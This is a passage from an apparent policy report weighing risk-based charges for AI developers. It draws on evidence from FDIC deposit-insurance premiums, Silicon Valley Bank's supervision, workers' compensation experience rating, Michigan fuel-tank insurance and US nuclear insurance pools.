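The failure rates show that the FDIC could tell safer banks from riskier ones, but not that higher premiums made any bank safer. That effect is hard to establish in the United States because the 1991 law applied to all insured banks and also forced supervisors to act sooner when a bank's capital fell, which could explain any improvement.

In *Effectiveness of Capital Regulation at U.S. Commercial Banks, 1985 to 1994* (2000), Armen Hovakimian and Edward Kane looked for changes in banks' behaviour. They used Merton's approach to estimate whether banks could make their government guarantee more valuable by taking more risk. They found that banks could, and that the 1991 reforms had reduced the problem without ending it. Their data cover only two years of risk-based premiums, when the best and worst classes of bank paid rates just 8 basis points apart.

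*How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting* (2003), co-written by Luc Laeven, applied the same idea to 56 countries in the 1990s. Deposit insurance encouraged risk-taking less where it included features such as risk-based premiums, limits on cover and losses shared with depositors. This result is promising, but countries that charge by risk may also have better supervisors, and comparing countries cannot fully separate the two effects.

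The clearest evidence that banks responded to the charge comes from a 2011 change to the exposure base, the liabilities on which premiums are charged. Until then, US banks paid premiums only on domestic deposits, so they could avoid premiums by borrowing from other sources. When the FDIC extended the base to nearly all liabilities, US banks shifted from volatile wholesale funding, such as short-term borrowing from financial firms, towards domestic deposits. Branches of foreign banks in the United States, which the change didn't affect, made no such shift. Garnett and colleagues take this finding from a 2013 study published by the Bank for International Settlements. Other banking reforms were under way at the time, but the foreign branches provide a useful comparison.

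Banks evidently respond to what they are charged for. That supports the idea of a levy, but it also means that AI developers would probably reduce whatever the exposure base measured, whether or not doing so made their work safer.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. Its assets had grown from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the bank had unrealized losses of $15.2 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $15.5 billion of capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to run. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for another $100 billion the next day.

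Examiners from the Federal Reserve and California gave SVB an overall CAMELS score of 2, or satisfactory, every year from 2017 to 2021. They gave its liquidity a 1, the best possible score. On August 17, 2022, less than seven months before the bank failed, they lowered the overall score to 3 because of weak management, but still considered its liquidity and its sensitivity to market risk satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that staff planned in January 2023 to lower the market-risk score, but the bank failed before they did.

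The Federal Reserve examined the delay in a review published two months after the failure. A new team had taken over SVB's supervision in 2021, when the bank became large enough to face stricter rules. By that autumn, the team was considering a poor rating for governance. Officials decided the team did not have enough evidence to overturn the satisfactory rating its predecessors had given a few months earlier. Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Supervisors had also spent fewer hours on SVB between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing rapidly.

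The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reached similar conclusions about the slow handover, and also found that examiners had paid too little attention to the effect of rising interest rates on the bank's bonds. Outsiders did not do much better. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, only one of 24 stock analysts recommended selling at the start of March 2023, and the bank's credit ratings had been stable for years.

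SVB's risk class was confidential, but the price schedule limits what it could have paid. In 2022 the starting rates for large banks ran from 3 to 30 basis points. On a base of about $194 billion, SVB would have paid between $58 million and $580 million a year. The FDIC estimated in May 2023 that the failure would cost its fund $16.1 billion. At that cost, the lowest premium would be fair for a bank with a 0.36% chance of failing each year, and the highest for one with a 3.6% chance. By late 2022, SVB was probably more likely to fail than even the highest rate implied. The economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that SVB's premium was very unlikely to have been anywhere near appropriate, because the pricing system did not seem to account for the risks that destroyed the bank.

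The government protected uninsured depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. By March 2024 the FDIC estimated the total loss from the two failures at $22.5 billion and expected to recover $19.2 billion of it through a special charge on the banking industry. Careful banks therefore paid for a careless one after it failed, much as careful AI developers would under shared residual liability.

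On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal and state bank regulators, finished its first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. The revision ties scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances, but each agency still has to adopt it. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that the draft would reduce scrutiny of management. SVB's history offers some support for both views. Management was the only component that examiners marked below satisfactory before the bank failed, so without it there might have been no downgrade. But the inspector general found that the examiners of large banks tended to concentrate on risk-management processes, which may help explain why they did not scrutinize SVB's bonds closely enough.

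### What carries over to AI developers

An AI regulator would lack much of what made bank ratings accurate. The FDIC insures thousands of banks and could test its formulas against hundreds of failures. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and none has caused the kind of disaster a levy would be meant to prevent. The FDIC had a milder version of this problem with large banks, because few had failed. It built its 2011 scorecard to predict how its own experts had ranked the banks at the end of 2009. An AI regulator could do the same with a panel of safety experts, but its formula would repeat the experts' mistakes. The FDIC could eventually check its prices against real failures, but an AI regulator could do this only if the disasters it hoped to prevent had happened.

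Banks also report their finances every quarter in a standard form. Some may make their figures look better around reporting dates, but supervisors can still compare one bank's capital ratio with another's, and AI safety has no equivalent number. SVB was only mid-sized compared with the largest banks, yet it had 15 full-time supervisors by the end of 2022, while AI companies have only begun to let outside assessors work inside them. Those 15 people had legal powers and standard accounts and still could not produce a timely rating, so a small team of AI inspectors will often be late too.

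The SVB case is a better guide to how a levy should handle rapid growth. The bank quadrupled in size while its examiners relied on old ratings, and the new team of examiners then had to prove that it no longer deserved a good one. An AI developer can change even faster, since its next model may have abilities that its last one lacked. A levy could put the burden of proof on the developer by letting a low modifier expire when the developer starts training a much larger model, and restoring it only after a new inspection. The FDIC did something similar for new banks in 2007. Those that qualified for the best risk category still had to pay the highest rate in that category until they were five years old.

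## Do firms have fewer accidents when premiums follow their risk?

Firms probably have fewer accidents when their premiums follow their risk, at least where accidents are common enough to count reliably. The clearest evidence comes from leaks in underground fuel tanks in the American Midwest, and the largest body of research concerns workplace injuries. Both are far more common than bank failures, so researchers can measure changes in safety over a few years.

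### The experience modifier

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for medical care and part of a worker's lost wages after an injury at work, whoever was at fault. Nearly every US state requires employers to buy it. The premium has the same three parts as a risk-rated levy. Payroll is the exposure base, the standard rate depends on the type of work, and the modifier reflects the employer's own injury record.

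In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates the modifiers. NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020) says it calculates 1.2 million a year and that 740,000 employers are large enough to qualify. In an example from NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, the standard rate is $63.17 per $100 of payroll for roofers and $0.75 for office staff. A company that pays its roofers $200,000 and its office staff $70,000 has a standard premium of $126,865. If its record gives it a modifier of 1.25, it pays $158,581.

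The formula compares the employer's losses, usually over three years, with those of an average employer:

modifier = (Aₚ + W × Aₓ + (1 − W) × Eₓ + B) ÷ (E + B)

- Aₚ is the employer's actual primary losses, meaning the part of each claim below a "split point". In 2021 this was $18,000 in most states.
- Aₓ is its actual excess losses, meaning the rest of each claim, up to a limit that each state sets.
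- E is the total losses expected of an average employer with the same payroll and type of work, and Eₓ is the excess part of that total.
- W is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the formula puts on the employer's actual excess losses. The remaining weight goes to the expected ones.
- B is the ballast, an amount added to both the top and the bottom to keep the modifier close to 1.

Suppose an employer has expected losses of 100 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars), of which 40 are primary and 60 are excess. W is 0.2 and B is 20. Its actual losses are 60 primary and 140 excess, so the modifier is

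(60 + 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 60 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) = 156 ÷ 120 = 1.30

The employer lost twice as much as expected, and its premium rises by 30%. If it had no losses, the numerator would still contain 48 of expected excess losses and 20 of ballast, so the modifier would be 68 ÷ 120, or 0.57.

The split between primary and excess losses makes the number of accidents matter more than their cost. This employer's modifier would be 0.98 if it had ten injuries costing $5,000 each, but 0.77 if it had a single injury costing $50,000. NCCI defends this by arguing that the cost of an accident is often a matter of chance. The death of a young worker with three children costs an insurer much more than the death of an older worker with no dependents, although the workplace may have been equally dangerous. In NCCI's sample calculation, an employer whose losses are 43% below expected still has a modifier of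 1.00, because its primary losses are higher than expected.

This also determines which accidents an employer has most reason to prevent. Suppose the employer in the example has a standard premium of $50,000 a year. An extra $10,000 claim raises its modifier by 10 ÷ 120, which costs it about $12,500 over three years, more than the claim itself. If a serious injury costs an extra $100,000, all of it excess loss, the employer pays only $25,000 more. It pays nothing extra for any part of a claim above the state's limit. A levy meant to prevent rare AI disasters could not copy this formula, because it charges employers the least per dollar for the largest losses.

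The modifier is also slow to reflect changes. For a modifier that took effect in January 2021, NCCI typically used data from policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. If an employer made its workplace safer at the start of 2020, the improvement would first affect its premium in 2022, and the years before the improvement would keep affecting it until 2024. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

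### How much a record should count

Actuaries call the weight they give to a payer's own record its "credibility", and they give the remaining weight to the average for similar payers. In the formula, the credibility of primary losses is E ÷ (E + B), or 0.83 in the example. The credibility of excess losses is W times that, or 0.17.

A simple model explains why credibility should depend on the number of accidents. Suppose accidents strike at random, but employers in the same trade differ in how dangerous they really are, with a standard deviation of half the average risk. If these differences follow a gamma distribution, which is a common assumption, the best estimate of an employer's risk relative to the average is

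(actual accidents + k) ÷ (expected accidents + k)

Here k is 1 divided by the square of the spread, so a spread of 0.5 gives a k of 4. The expression has the same form as the modifier, with k as the ballast. The table applies the expression to three hypothetical payers.

| Payer | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Best modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer, three years | 100 | 130 | 1.29 |
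| Small employer, three years | 0.3 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Small employer, three years | 0.3 | 1 | 1.16 |
| AI developer with a 1% yearly risk of disaster, ten years | 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The large employer had 30% more accidents than expected, and its premium should reflect nearly all of that excess. The small employer's record mostly reflects luck. Without ballast to stabilize it, the small employer's premium would more than triple after one injury and fall to zero if it had none. The AI developer should receive a discount of only 2% for ten years without a disaster.

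That last figure depends on how much developers differ in risk. If the standard deviation were twice the average risk instead of half, k would be 0.25, and the same clean decade would justify a discount of 29%. An insurer can estimate this spread for roofing companies from thousands of past claims, but nobody can do so for AI disasters. A regulator would therefore not know how much credibility to give a developer's record, even once the developer had one.

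NCCI varies W and B with employer size so that large employers' premiums follow their own losses more closely. A document from SAIF, Oregon's state-chartered workers' compensation insurer, describes a proposal to give large employers' records even more credibility and small employers' records even less.

### Injuries at work

If experience rating makes employers more careful, the effect should be strongest in large firms, because their premiums depend more on their own claims. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, tested this by comparing how injury rates in large and small firms respond when states pay injured workers more generous benefits. Higher benefits may lead workers to take less care or claim more readily, which raises the recorded injury rate. They also make each injury more expensive for large firms, which gives these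 employers more reason to prevent injuries. This second effect is weak in small firms that pay roughly the average premium, so higher benefits should raise injury rates less in large firms than in small ones.

Ruser tested this on 25 US manufacturing industries and broadly found that pattern. The test is indirect, because large firms differ from small ones in many ways besides their premiums. For example, large firms may have safety staff who respond to any increase in the cost of injuries.

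Deaths are useful evidence because workers cannot exaggerate them and employers can rarely hide them. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found lower death rates at work where benefits were more generous, which suggests that employers responded to the cost of injuries. But this finding reflects the whole compensation system and does not isolate the effect of the modifier.

Researchers can also compare claims before and after a government changes its pricing rules. British Columbia introduced a modest form of experience rating in 1986. Claims for short-term disabilities and for injuries that needed only medical care became less frequent, but the cost of most types of claim did not change. Minor claims could have fallen because workplaces became safer or because employers discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries. After the Dutch government stopped experience-rating small firms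 in the early 2000s, more of their workers entered the disability insurance scheme. The firms could have put less effort into preventing illness and injury, or into bringing sick employees back to work.

In *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Harrington and Danzon studied 24 US states between 1984 and 1990, when some state regulators were holding premiums down. The results suggest that this made injuries more frequent or more severe, as one would expect if dangerous employers were paying too little. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because regulators face the most pressure to hold premiums down where costs are already rising. But the finding is a warning for any government that softens its highest charges, as the FDIC did for weak banks.

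In a 2007 systematic review, Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, but limited and mixed evidence on the effect of introducing it for the first time. Employers respond to what injuries cost them, but nobody can say confidently how much of that response is prevention.

The size of the effect may also depend on who else pays for injuries. *The Role of Private Insurance in Governing Work-Related Risks* argues that private insurers may gain little from distinguishing between safe and dangerous employers if public compensation schemes have more money at stake. An insurer will not pay for a thorough inspection when most of the savings go to the public scheme.

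### Fuel tanks in Michigan

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) is the best direct comparison of flat and risk-based charges. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds in 1988 or 1989.

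State funds of this kind typically charged about $100 a year for each tank and raised the rest of their money from a fuel tax. An owner with a rusting steel tank paid the same fee as one with a new fibreglass tank. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its own to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

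The private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's prices in 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10% to 20% to the price. In the terms used for levies, the insurers relied mainly on practice rating, with experience rating as a smaller adjustment.

These prices were high enough to change an owner's decision. A gas station owner with three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks would cut the premium by about $3,300 by replacing them now instead of next year. Yin and colleagues estimated that doing the work a year early would cost the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, which leaves a saving of about $600. An owner in Illinois would bear the same $2,700 cost with no reduction in the fund's flat fee.

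They compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. The table shows the average number of leaks a year per 100 sites, including closed sites.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

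Leaks became less common everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, this amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided. At an average of $125,000 each, cleaning them up would have cost about $400 million.

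About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these sites stayed the same in Michigan, but grew by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from closures. Similar shares of sites closed in the two states, but owners in Michigan closed leakier ones, and closed them sooner. A charge that follows risk can therefore make an industry safer both by driving out its most dangerous operators and by improving those that remain.

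The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, switched. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. The margins of error are small, but they allow for mistakes in recording leaks, not for the possibility that Michigan would have diverged from its neighbours anyway. Installation dates were missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan and 53% in Illinois, so the researchers had to estimate how many sites were active, though this does not affect the count of leaks. The researchers asked others to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

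The switch also made most Michigan owners pay much more on average, so a high flat charge might have produced some of the same results. Michigan sites that stayed open reduced their number of tanks by 16%, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. That reduction looks like a response to the higher average charge. But a flat charge could not have rewarded owners for replacing old tanks in particular. Some insurers also refused to cover the worst tanks, so prices were not the only pressure on owners.

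Underreporting is another possible explanation, because privately insured owners faced higher premiums if they reported a leak. Yin and colleagues thought it unlikely to explain much. Officials in both Michigan and Illinois inspected 30% to 40% of tanks each year, owners risked fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, and an inspection when a tank closed would usually reveal any leak.

On balance, the study is good evidence that firms respond when a charge depends on specific precautions. But the insurers had an easy task because they knew that old steel rusts, could check a tank's age and material from documents, and had learned from thousands of leaks which tanks failed. An AI regulator would need safety measures that are as easy to verify and as closely connected to accidents.

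### Can insurers regulate conduct?

The Michigan result is part of a wider dispute among legal scholars over whether insurance can substitute for regulation. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and have better reasons to use that knowledge. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can offer lower premiums and win customers, while a government inspector earns the same salary whether or not the rules prevent accidents.

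A shorter version for the Cato Institute compares risk-based premiums to Pigouvian taxes. A regulator writing a rule has to decide whether every firm should adopt a precaution, while an insurer only has to estimate how much the precaution reduces expected losses and offer a discount of that size. Suppose a safety device prevents $10,000 of expected losses. A firm that can install it for $4,000 will do so to get the discount, but a firm whose building raises the cost to $15,000 will not. A rule would require both firms to install it or neither. The same reasoning supports a risk-rated levy if the regulator can estimate how much each precaution reduces expected losses.

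The fuel tank study is one of Ben-Shahar and Logue's main pieces of evidence, but they also give examples from several industries. Some environmental insurers offer discounts of up to 30% to firms that join private safety schemes that include audits. Home insurers fund a laboratory that tests how buildings withstand hurricanes, and they rate how well local authorities enforce building codes. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers always regulate better than governments, and they accept that an insurer's interests can conflict with society's.

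The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this case is too optimistic. Their central objection is that most of what insurers do about safety only offsets the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. Suppose a group of uninsured firms would have 100 accidents a year. With insurance at a flat price they have 130, and with risk-based premiums they have 110. Risk-based pricing has prevented 20 accidents, but the firms still have 10 more than they would without insurance.

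The Michigan study doesn't settle this point, because it compares two kinds of insurance and includes no uninsured firms. The fall it shows is like the one from 130 to 110. Uninsured firms may also be less careful than Abraham and Schwarcz's argument implies if they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, as may be true of many small gas stations. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak fail for this reason, and that firms may also ignore safety rules that agencies struggle to enforce. If so, compulsory insurance could make firms more careful than they were without it.

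The objection is much weaker for a levy, because a levy provides no insurance cover and so does not cause the extra 30 accidents. If developers respond to the modifier as tank owners did, the number of accidents should fall below 100.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition encourages insurers to prevent losses. As Trout explains their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement. A government that charges a levy has no rivals, so it would not have this problem. Trout cites research showing that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses.

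More troubling, insurers may reduce liability without reducing harm. A liability insurer saves money if its customer has fewer accidents, but also if victims cannot prove that the customer was at fault. Trout describes insurers that coach employers to avoid discrimination lawsuits more than to treat their staff fairly, and cyber insurers that hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Clear, strict liability makes such tactics less useful. A levy based on reported incidents would similarly tempt developers to report fewer incidents without reducing harm.

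Both sides accept that insurance sometimes improves safety, so the question is when. Trout finds that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has at best made firms slightly more careful and has sometimes made them less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution has tended to reduce harm. But the evidence on catastrophic pollution includes the fuel tank studies. Although a $125,000 leak can ruin a gas station, such leaks happened thousands of times and insurers learned from them, which makes them more like workplace injuries than an AI disaster.

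The results are more consistent for specialist insurers. Even sceptics agree that insurers concentrating on one industry can reduce losses, because their staff understand the technology. Direct monitoring also seems to help. Trout cites research by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on US drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average and became 30% safer. But they had volunteered, and an insurer can measure hard braking more easily than a regulator can measure the quality of an AI developer's testing.

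*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends the sceptical argument to AI, drawing partly on the record of cyber insurance. A levy would avoid some of its criticisms but would lack some of an insurer's tools. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff) identifies seven ways liability insurers influence conduct, and risk-based pricing is only one of them. Insurers also choose whom to cover, write conditions into contracts, manage claims, advise customers on preventing losses, pay for research and work with public regulators. A government could add some of these functions to a levy, such as by having its inspectors advise developers on how to earn a lower modifier.

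A levy could not easily give the agency running it the financial stake that an insurer has in judging risk correctly. An agency that gave a dangerous AI developer a low modifier would collect less revenue, but it would not have to pay if the developer caused a disaster. Ben-Shahar and Logue's doubts about government regulators therefore apply to a levy as well, unless its designers find another way to hold inspectors accountable for bad ratings.

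## How did nuclear insurance pools use prices and inspections?

US nuclear insurers inspect the reactors they cover and can charge more for badly run ones. But a reactor's liability premium depends more on its size and location than on how well it is run. Operators put stronger pressure on each other to run reactors safely, through a shared inspection body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

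Unlike roofing and gas stations, nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that its worst accidents are very rare and a single one could cost more than the company responsible could pay.

### Who pays after an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee money for accident victims and to persuade private companies to build reactors. The act caps what the industry can owe for one accident. The cap is now a little over $16 billion, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

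Operators provide the money in two layers. First, they buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess through retrospective premiums, which are charged only after a loss and are capped at about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that an owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full amount could take more than six years to collect. If the money seemed likely to run out, each owner would owe up to 5% more. Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to provide further relief.

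The act also channels liability to the operator. If a faulty pump causes an accident, the operator's insurance pays on behalf of the pump's manufacturer too. After a severe release of radiation, the operator and its insurers give up most of their legal defences, and victims need only show that the release harmed them.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool that sells the first layer of cover on behalf of ordinary insurance companies. It had 23 members in 2019. The law makes operators of large reactors buy as much cover as private insurers will sell, so the size of this layer shows how much risk insurers are willing to take. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC, lists the limits since 1957. The pool began with $60 million, or $546 million in 2019 dollars, and offered $450 million in 2019. Insurers were therefore not willing to cover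 more in real terms after six decades of experience, which is discouraging for AI proposals that expect private cover to grow as insurers learn.

### Charges that ignore care

The table shows the main charges that US reactor operators have faced. The last row is for damage to the plant itself, which a separate insurer covers.

| Charge | Amount | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Former government indemnity fee | Varied by reactor | Maximum power output |
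| First-layer liability premium | About $1.1 million a year for an average one-reactor site (2025) | Mostly size and location, partly operating record |
| Cover for workers' lawsuits | $67,000 a year per reactor (2019) | Nothing; it is flat |
| Yearly fee for the second layer | $30,000 per reactor (2019) | Nothing; it is flat |
| Retrospective premium after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor | Total damage, shared equally |
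| Property insurance | $4.8 million a year for one two-reactor site (2014) | The insurer's view of the risk, including safety ratings |

The government's fee dates from the act's early decades, when the government promised to cover damage above the private limit. Congress created the retrospective premiums in 1975. According to a timeline from American Nuclear Insurers, the two private layers later provided more cover for large reactors than the government had promised.

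The retrospective premium is the largest charge in the system, and it does not depend on who was careless. If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would cover the rest at $15.8 million per reactor. A company with ten well-run reactors would pay $158 million, while the company that caused the accident would pay $15.8 million if it owned only one reactor.

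A company with one reactor therefore pays about one cent of each dollar of damage in this layer that it could have prevented, and its peers pay the other 99 cents. This does little to make the company careful, but it gives every other operator a reason to care how that company runs its plant.

### The liability insurers' engineers

According to Arceneaux and colleagues, ANI rates each reactor on its type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually make the most difference, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage. For operating history, the pool compares a reactor's radiation releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with those of all the reactors it insures, then gives a credit or adds a charge.

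This method falls between experience rating and practice rating. Even after 60 years, the pool has too few claims to base prices on, so it looks for warning signs that are more common than claims. Its underwriters still rely mainly on judgment. An AI regulator could use safety incidents in a similar way if developers reported them honestly.

The pool's engineers also visit the plants to collect information for setting premiums and to recommend ways to make losses less likely, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. They were already making periodic inspections by 1980, when a conference paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure*, described growing concern about claims from workers exposed to radiation in their normal jobs. Insurers have reason to worry about such claims, but a levy meant to prevent disasters would need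 inspectors who concentrated on rarer events.

Inspection did not always lead to different prices. The pool charges the same amount per reactor for cover against workers' lawsuits because it has found no clear difference between sites in the risk of such claims.

Arceneaux and colleagues describe the credits and charges for operating history without giving amounts, but the amounts must be small. The average one-reactor site paid $987,000 for its first-layer cover in 2019, so even a charge that doubled this premium would have added only about $1 million a year. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor brings in that much revenue in about a day.

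The largest discount in the published averages is for a second reactor at the same site, and it doesn't depend on how carefully the operator runs the site. Sites with two reactors paid about $1.5 million, so the second reactor cost roughly half as much to insure as the first. The pool gives this discount because both reactors share one policy limit.

Refunds weaken the incentive further, as they could in a mutual owned by AI developers. The pool puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims and returns part of it ten years later, in an amount that depends on the whole industry's losses. In 2018, it returned 70% of the premiums paid in 2008. If the pool made refunds in proportion to premiums, a careless operator would have got back 70% of any extra it had paid for its poor record.

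### A mutual with more power over its members

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own, covers damage to the plants and the cost of cleaning them up. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to carry this insurance because it worried that they could not afford to clean up their sites. They must have at least $1.06 billion of coverage per site, and NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance.

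NEIL's prices are the clearest case of risk rating in the nuclear system. They depend partly on grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspection body the industry set up after Three Mile Island. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and found that NEIL charged sites with top grades less than sites with lower grades. NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies.

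*Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark 2015), a letter from the operator of the South Texas Project to the NRC, includes the site's NEIL policy for 2014. The premium was $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover, so a 10% discount, for example, would have saved the operator about $480,000 a year. NEIL could also demand up to ten times the premium, or $47.85 million, in retrospective payments, so a bad accident at one member's plant could be expensive for all the others.

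The policy let NEIL inspect the site at any reasonable time. If the operator broke one of NEIL's mandatory safety standards, NEIL could raise the premium or the deductible (the part of a loss that the operator pays itself), or suspend some of the cover. An increase normally took effect 31 days after NEIL notified the operator, and once it ended, the operator got back part of the extra premium. If NEIL found a dangerous condition, it could ask the operator to take the equipment out of service, and if the operator refused, NEIL could suspend cover immediately.

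The workers' compensation modifier takes years to reflect an improvement, while NEIL's surcharges start within weeks and last until the insurer lifts them. An AI levy could copy NEIL's timing, so that a developer that let its security lapse could face a higher charge the following month and have a reason to fix the problem quickly.

The policy also imposed a surcharge if INPO gave the plant a 5, its worst grade. This clause probably had little effect. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s, and a plant with that grade had to shut down, which would cost far more than any likely surcharge.

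NEIL insures operators mainly against their own losses, while a levy on AI developers would be meant to protect outsiders. The difference matters less for reactors than it might for AI, because the precautions that stop a reactor core from melting protect both the plant and its neighbours. If an AI model helped someone build a weapon, the weapon might harm outsiders without damaging the developer's own property.

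### How operators came to police each other

INPO is a non-profit organization whose board consists mostly of utility chief executives. According to the oil spill commission, as of about 2010 INPO sent a team of around 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The process took five to six weeks, including two on site.

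INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5. About 40% received a 1, another 40% to 50% a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. The commission quoted one chief executive as saying that this focused all the industry's leaders on whichever company was doing badly. Other companies sometimes lent the poor performer staff to help it improve.

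The timing suggests that shared liability did not produce this system by itself. The operators did depend on one another, as the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, implies. But retrospective premiums had existed for four years before the operators created INPO in December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident and after a presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards.

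Three Mile Island did not trigger the retrospective premiums either. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. Shared liability gave operators a reason to watch each other, but probably not the main one. They had more to fear from the public and the government, which might turn against every reactor after a second accident.

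Insurance mattered more in keeping operators inside INPO. NEIL required its members to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight. A company that left INPO risked losing its property insurance, which the NRC required it to have. The commission reported that no company had ever left. This suggests that requiring AI developers to join a strict inspection scheme in order to operate could achieve more than offering them a modest discount on the levy for joining.

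INPO also relied on the NRC. It told the agency about serious problems at particular plants, so an operator that ignored its peers could expect to hear from a regulator that could shut its plant down. The commission concluded that industry policing could supplement government oversight but not replace it. As a warning, it cited a voluntary programme under which the Securities and Exchange Commission had let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency ended the programme in 2008 after some of those banks failed.

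### Did insurance make reactors safer?

US reactors have become much safer by the usual measures. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reports in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over 20 years, continuing a trend that began in the 1980s. Severe accidents are too rare for a count to show how the risk has changed, so it has to be modeled. By NRC model estimates, better equipment and fewer disruptions cut the risk to between a third and a seventh of its earlier level.

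It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to insurance. Every large US reactor has to be insured, and nearly all deal with the same two insurers, so researchers can't make a comparison like the one between fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. The NRC's rules, INPO's inspections and the insurers' demands also changed around the same time, after Three Mile Island.

The timing suggests that liability premiums were not the main reason operators changed how they ran their plants. Arceneaux and colleagues note that prices rose only modestly after the accident, while operators were making those changes. The industry's total liability premiums more than tripled over the next decade, from $20 million in 1979 to $71 million in 1989, partly because insurers raised their limits. But the total was still small for an industry with around a hundred reactors.

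Market reform may also have helped to sustain the trend that began in the 1980s, although it came too late to have started it. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought up reactors. An owner selling into a competitive market loses income whenever a plant stops unexpectedly, so it has a reason to maintain equipment well, and some of that maintenance also prevents accidents.

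INPO's own leaders naturally give it much of the credit. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's chief executive and a former chairman told the oil spill commission how self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry. The commission largely accepted their account. Most likely, the regulator and INPO were responsible for most of the improvement in safety, while insurers increased INPO's influence and premiums played a minor part.

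### Is the cap a subsidy?

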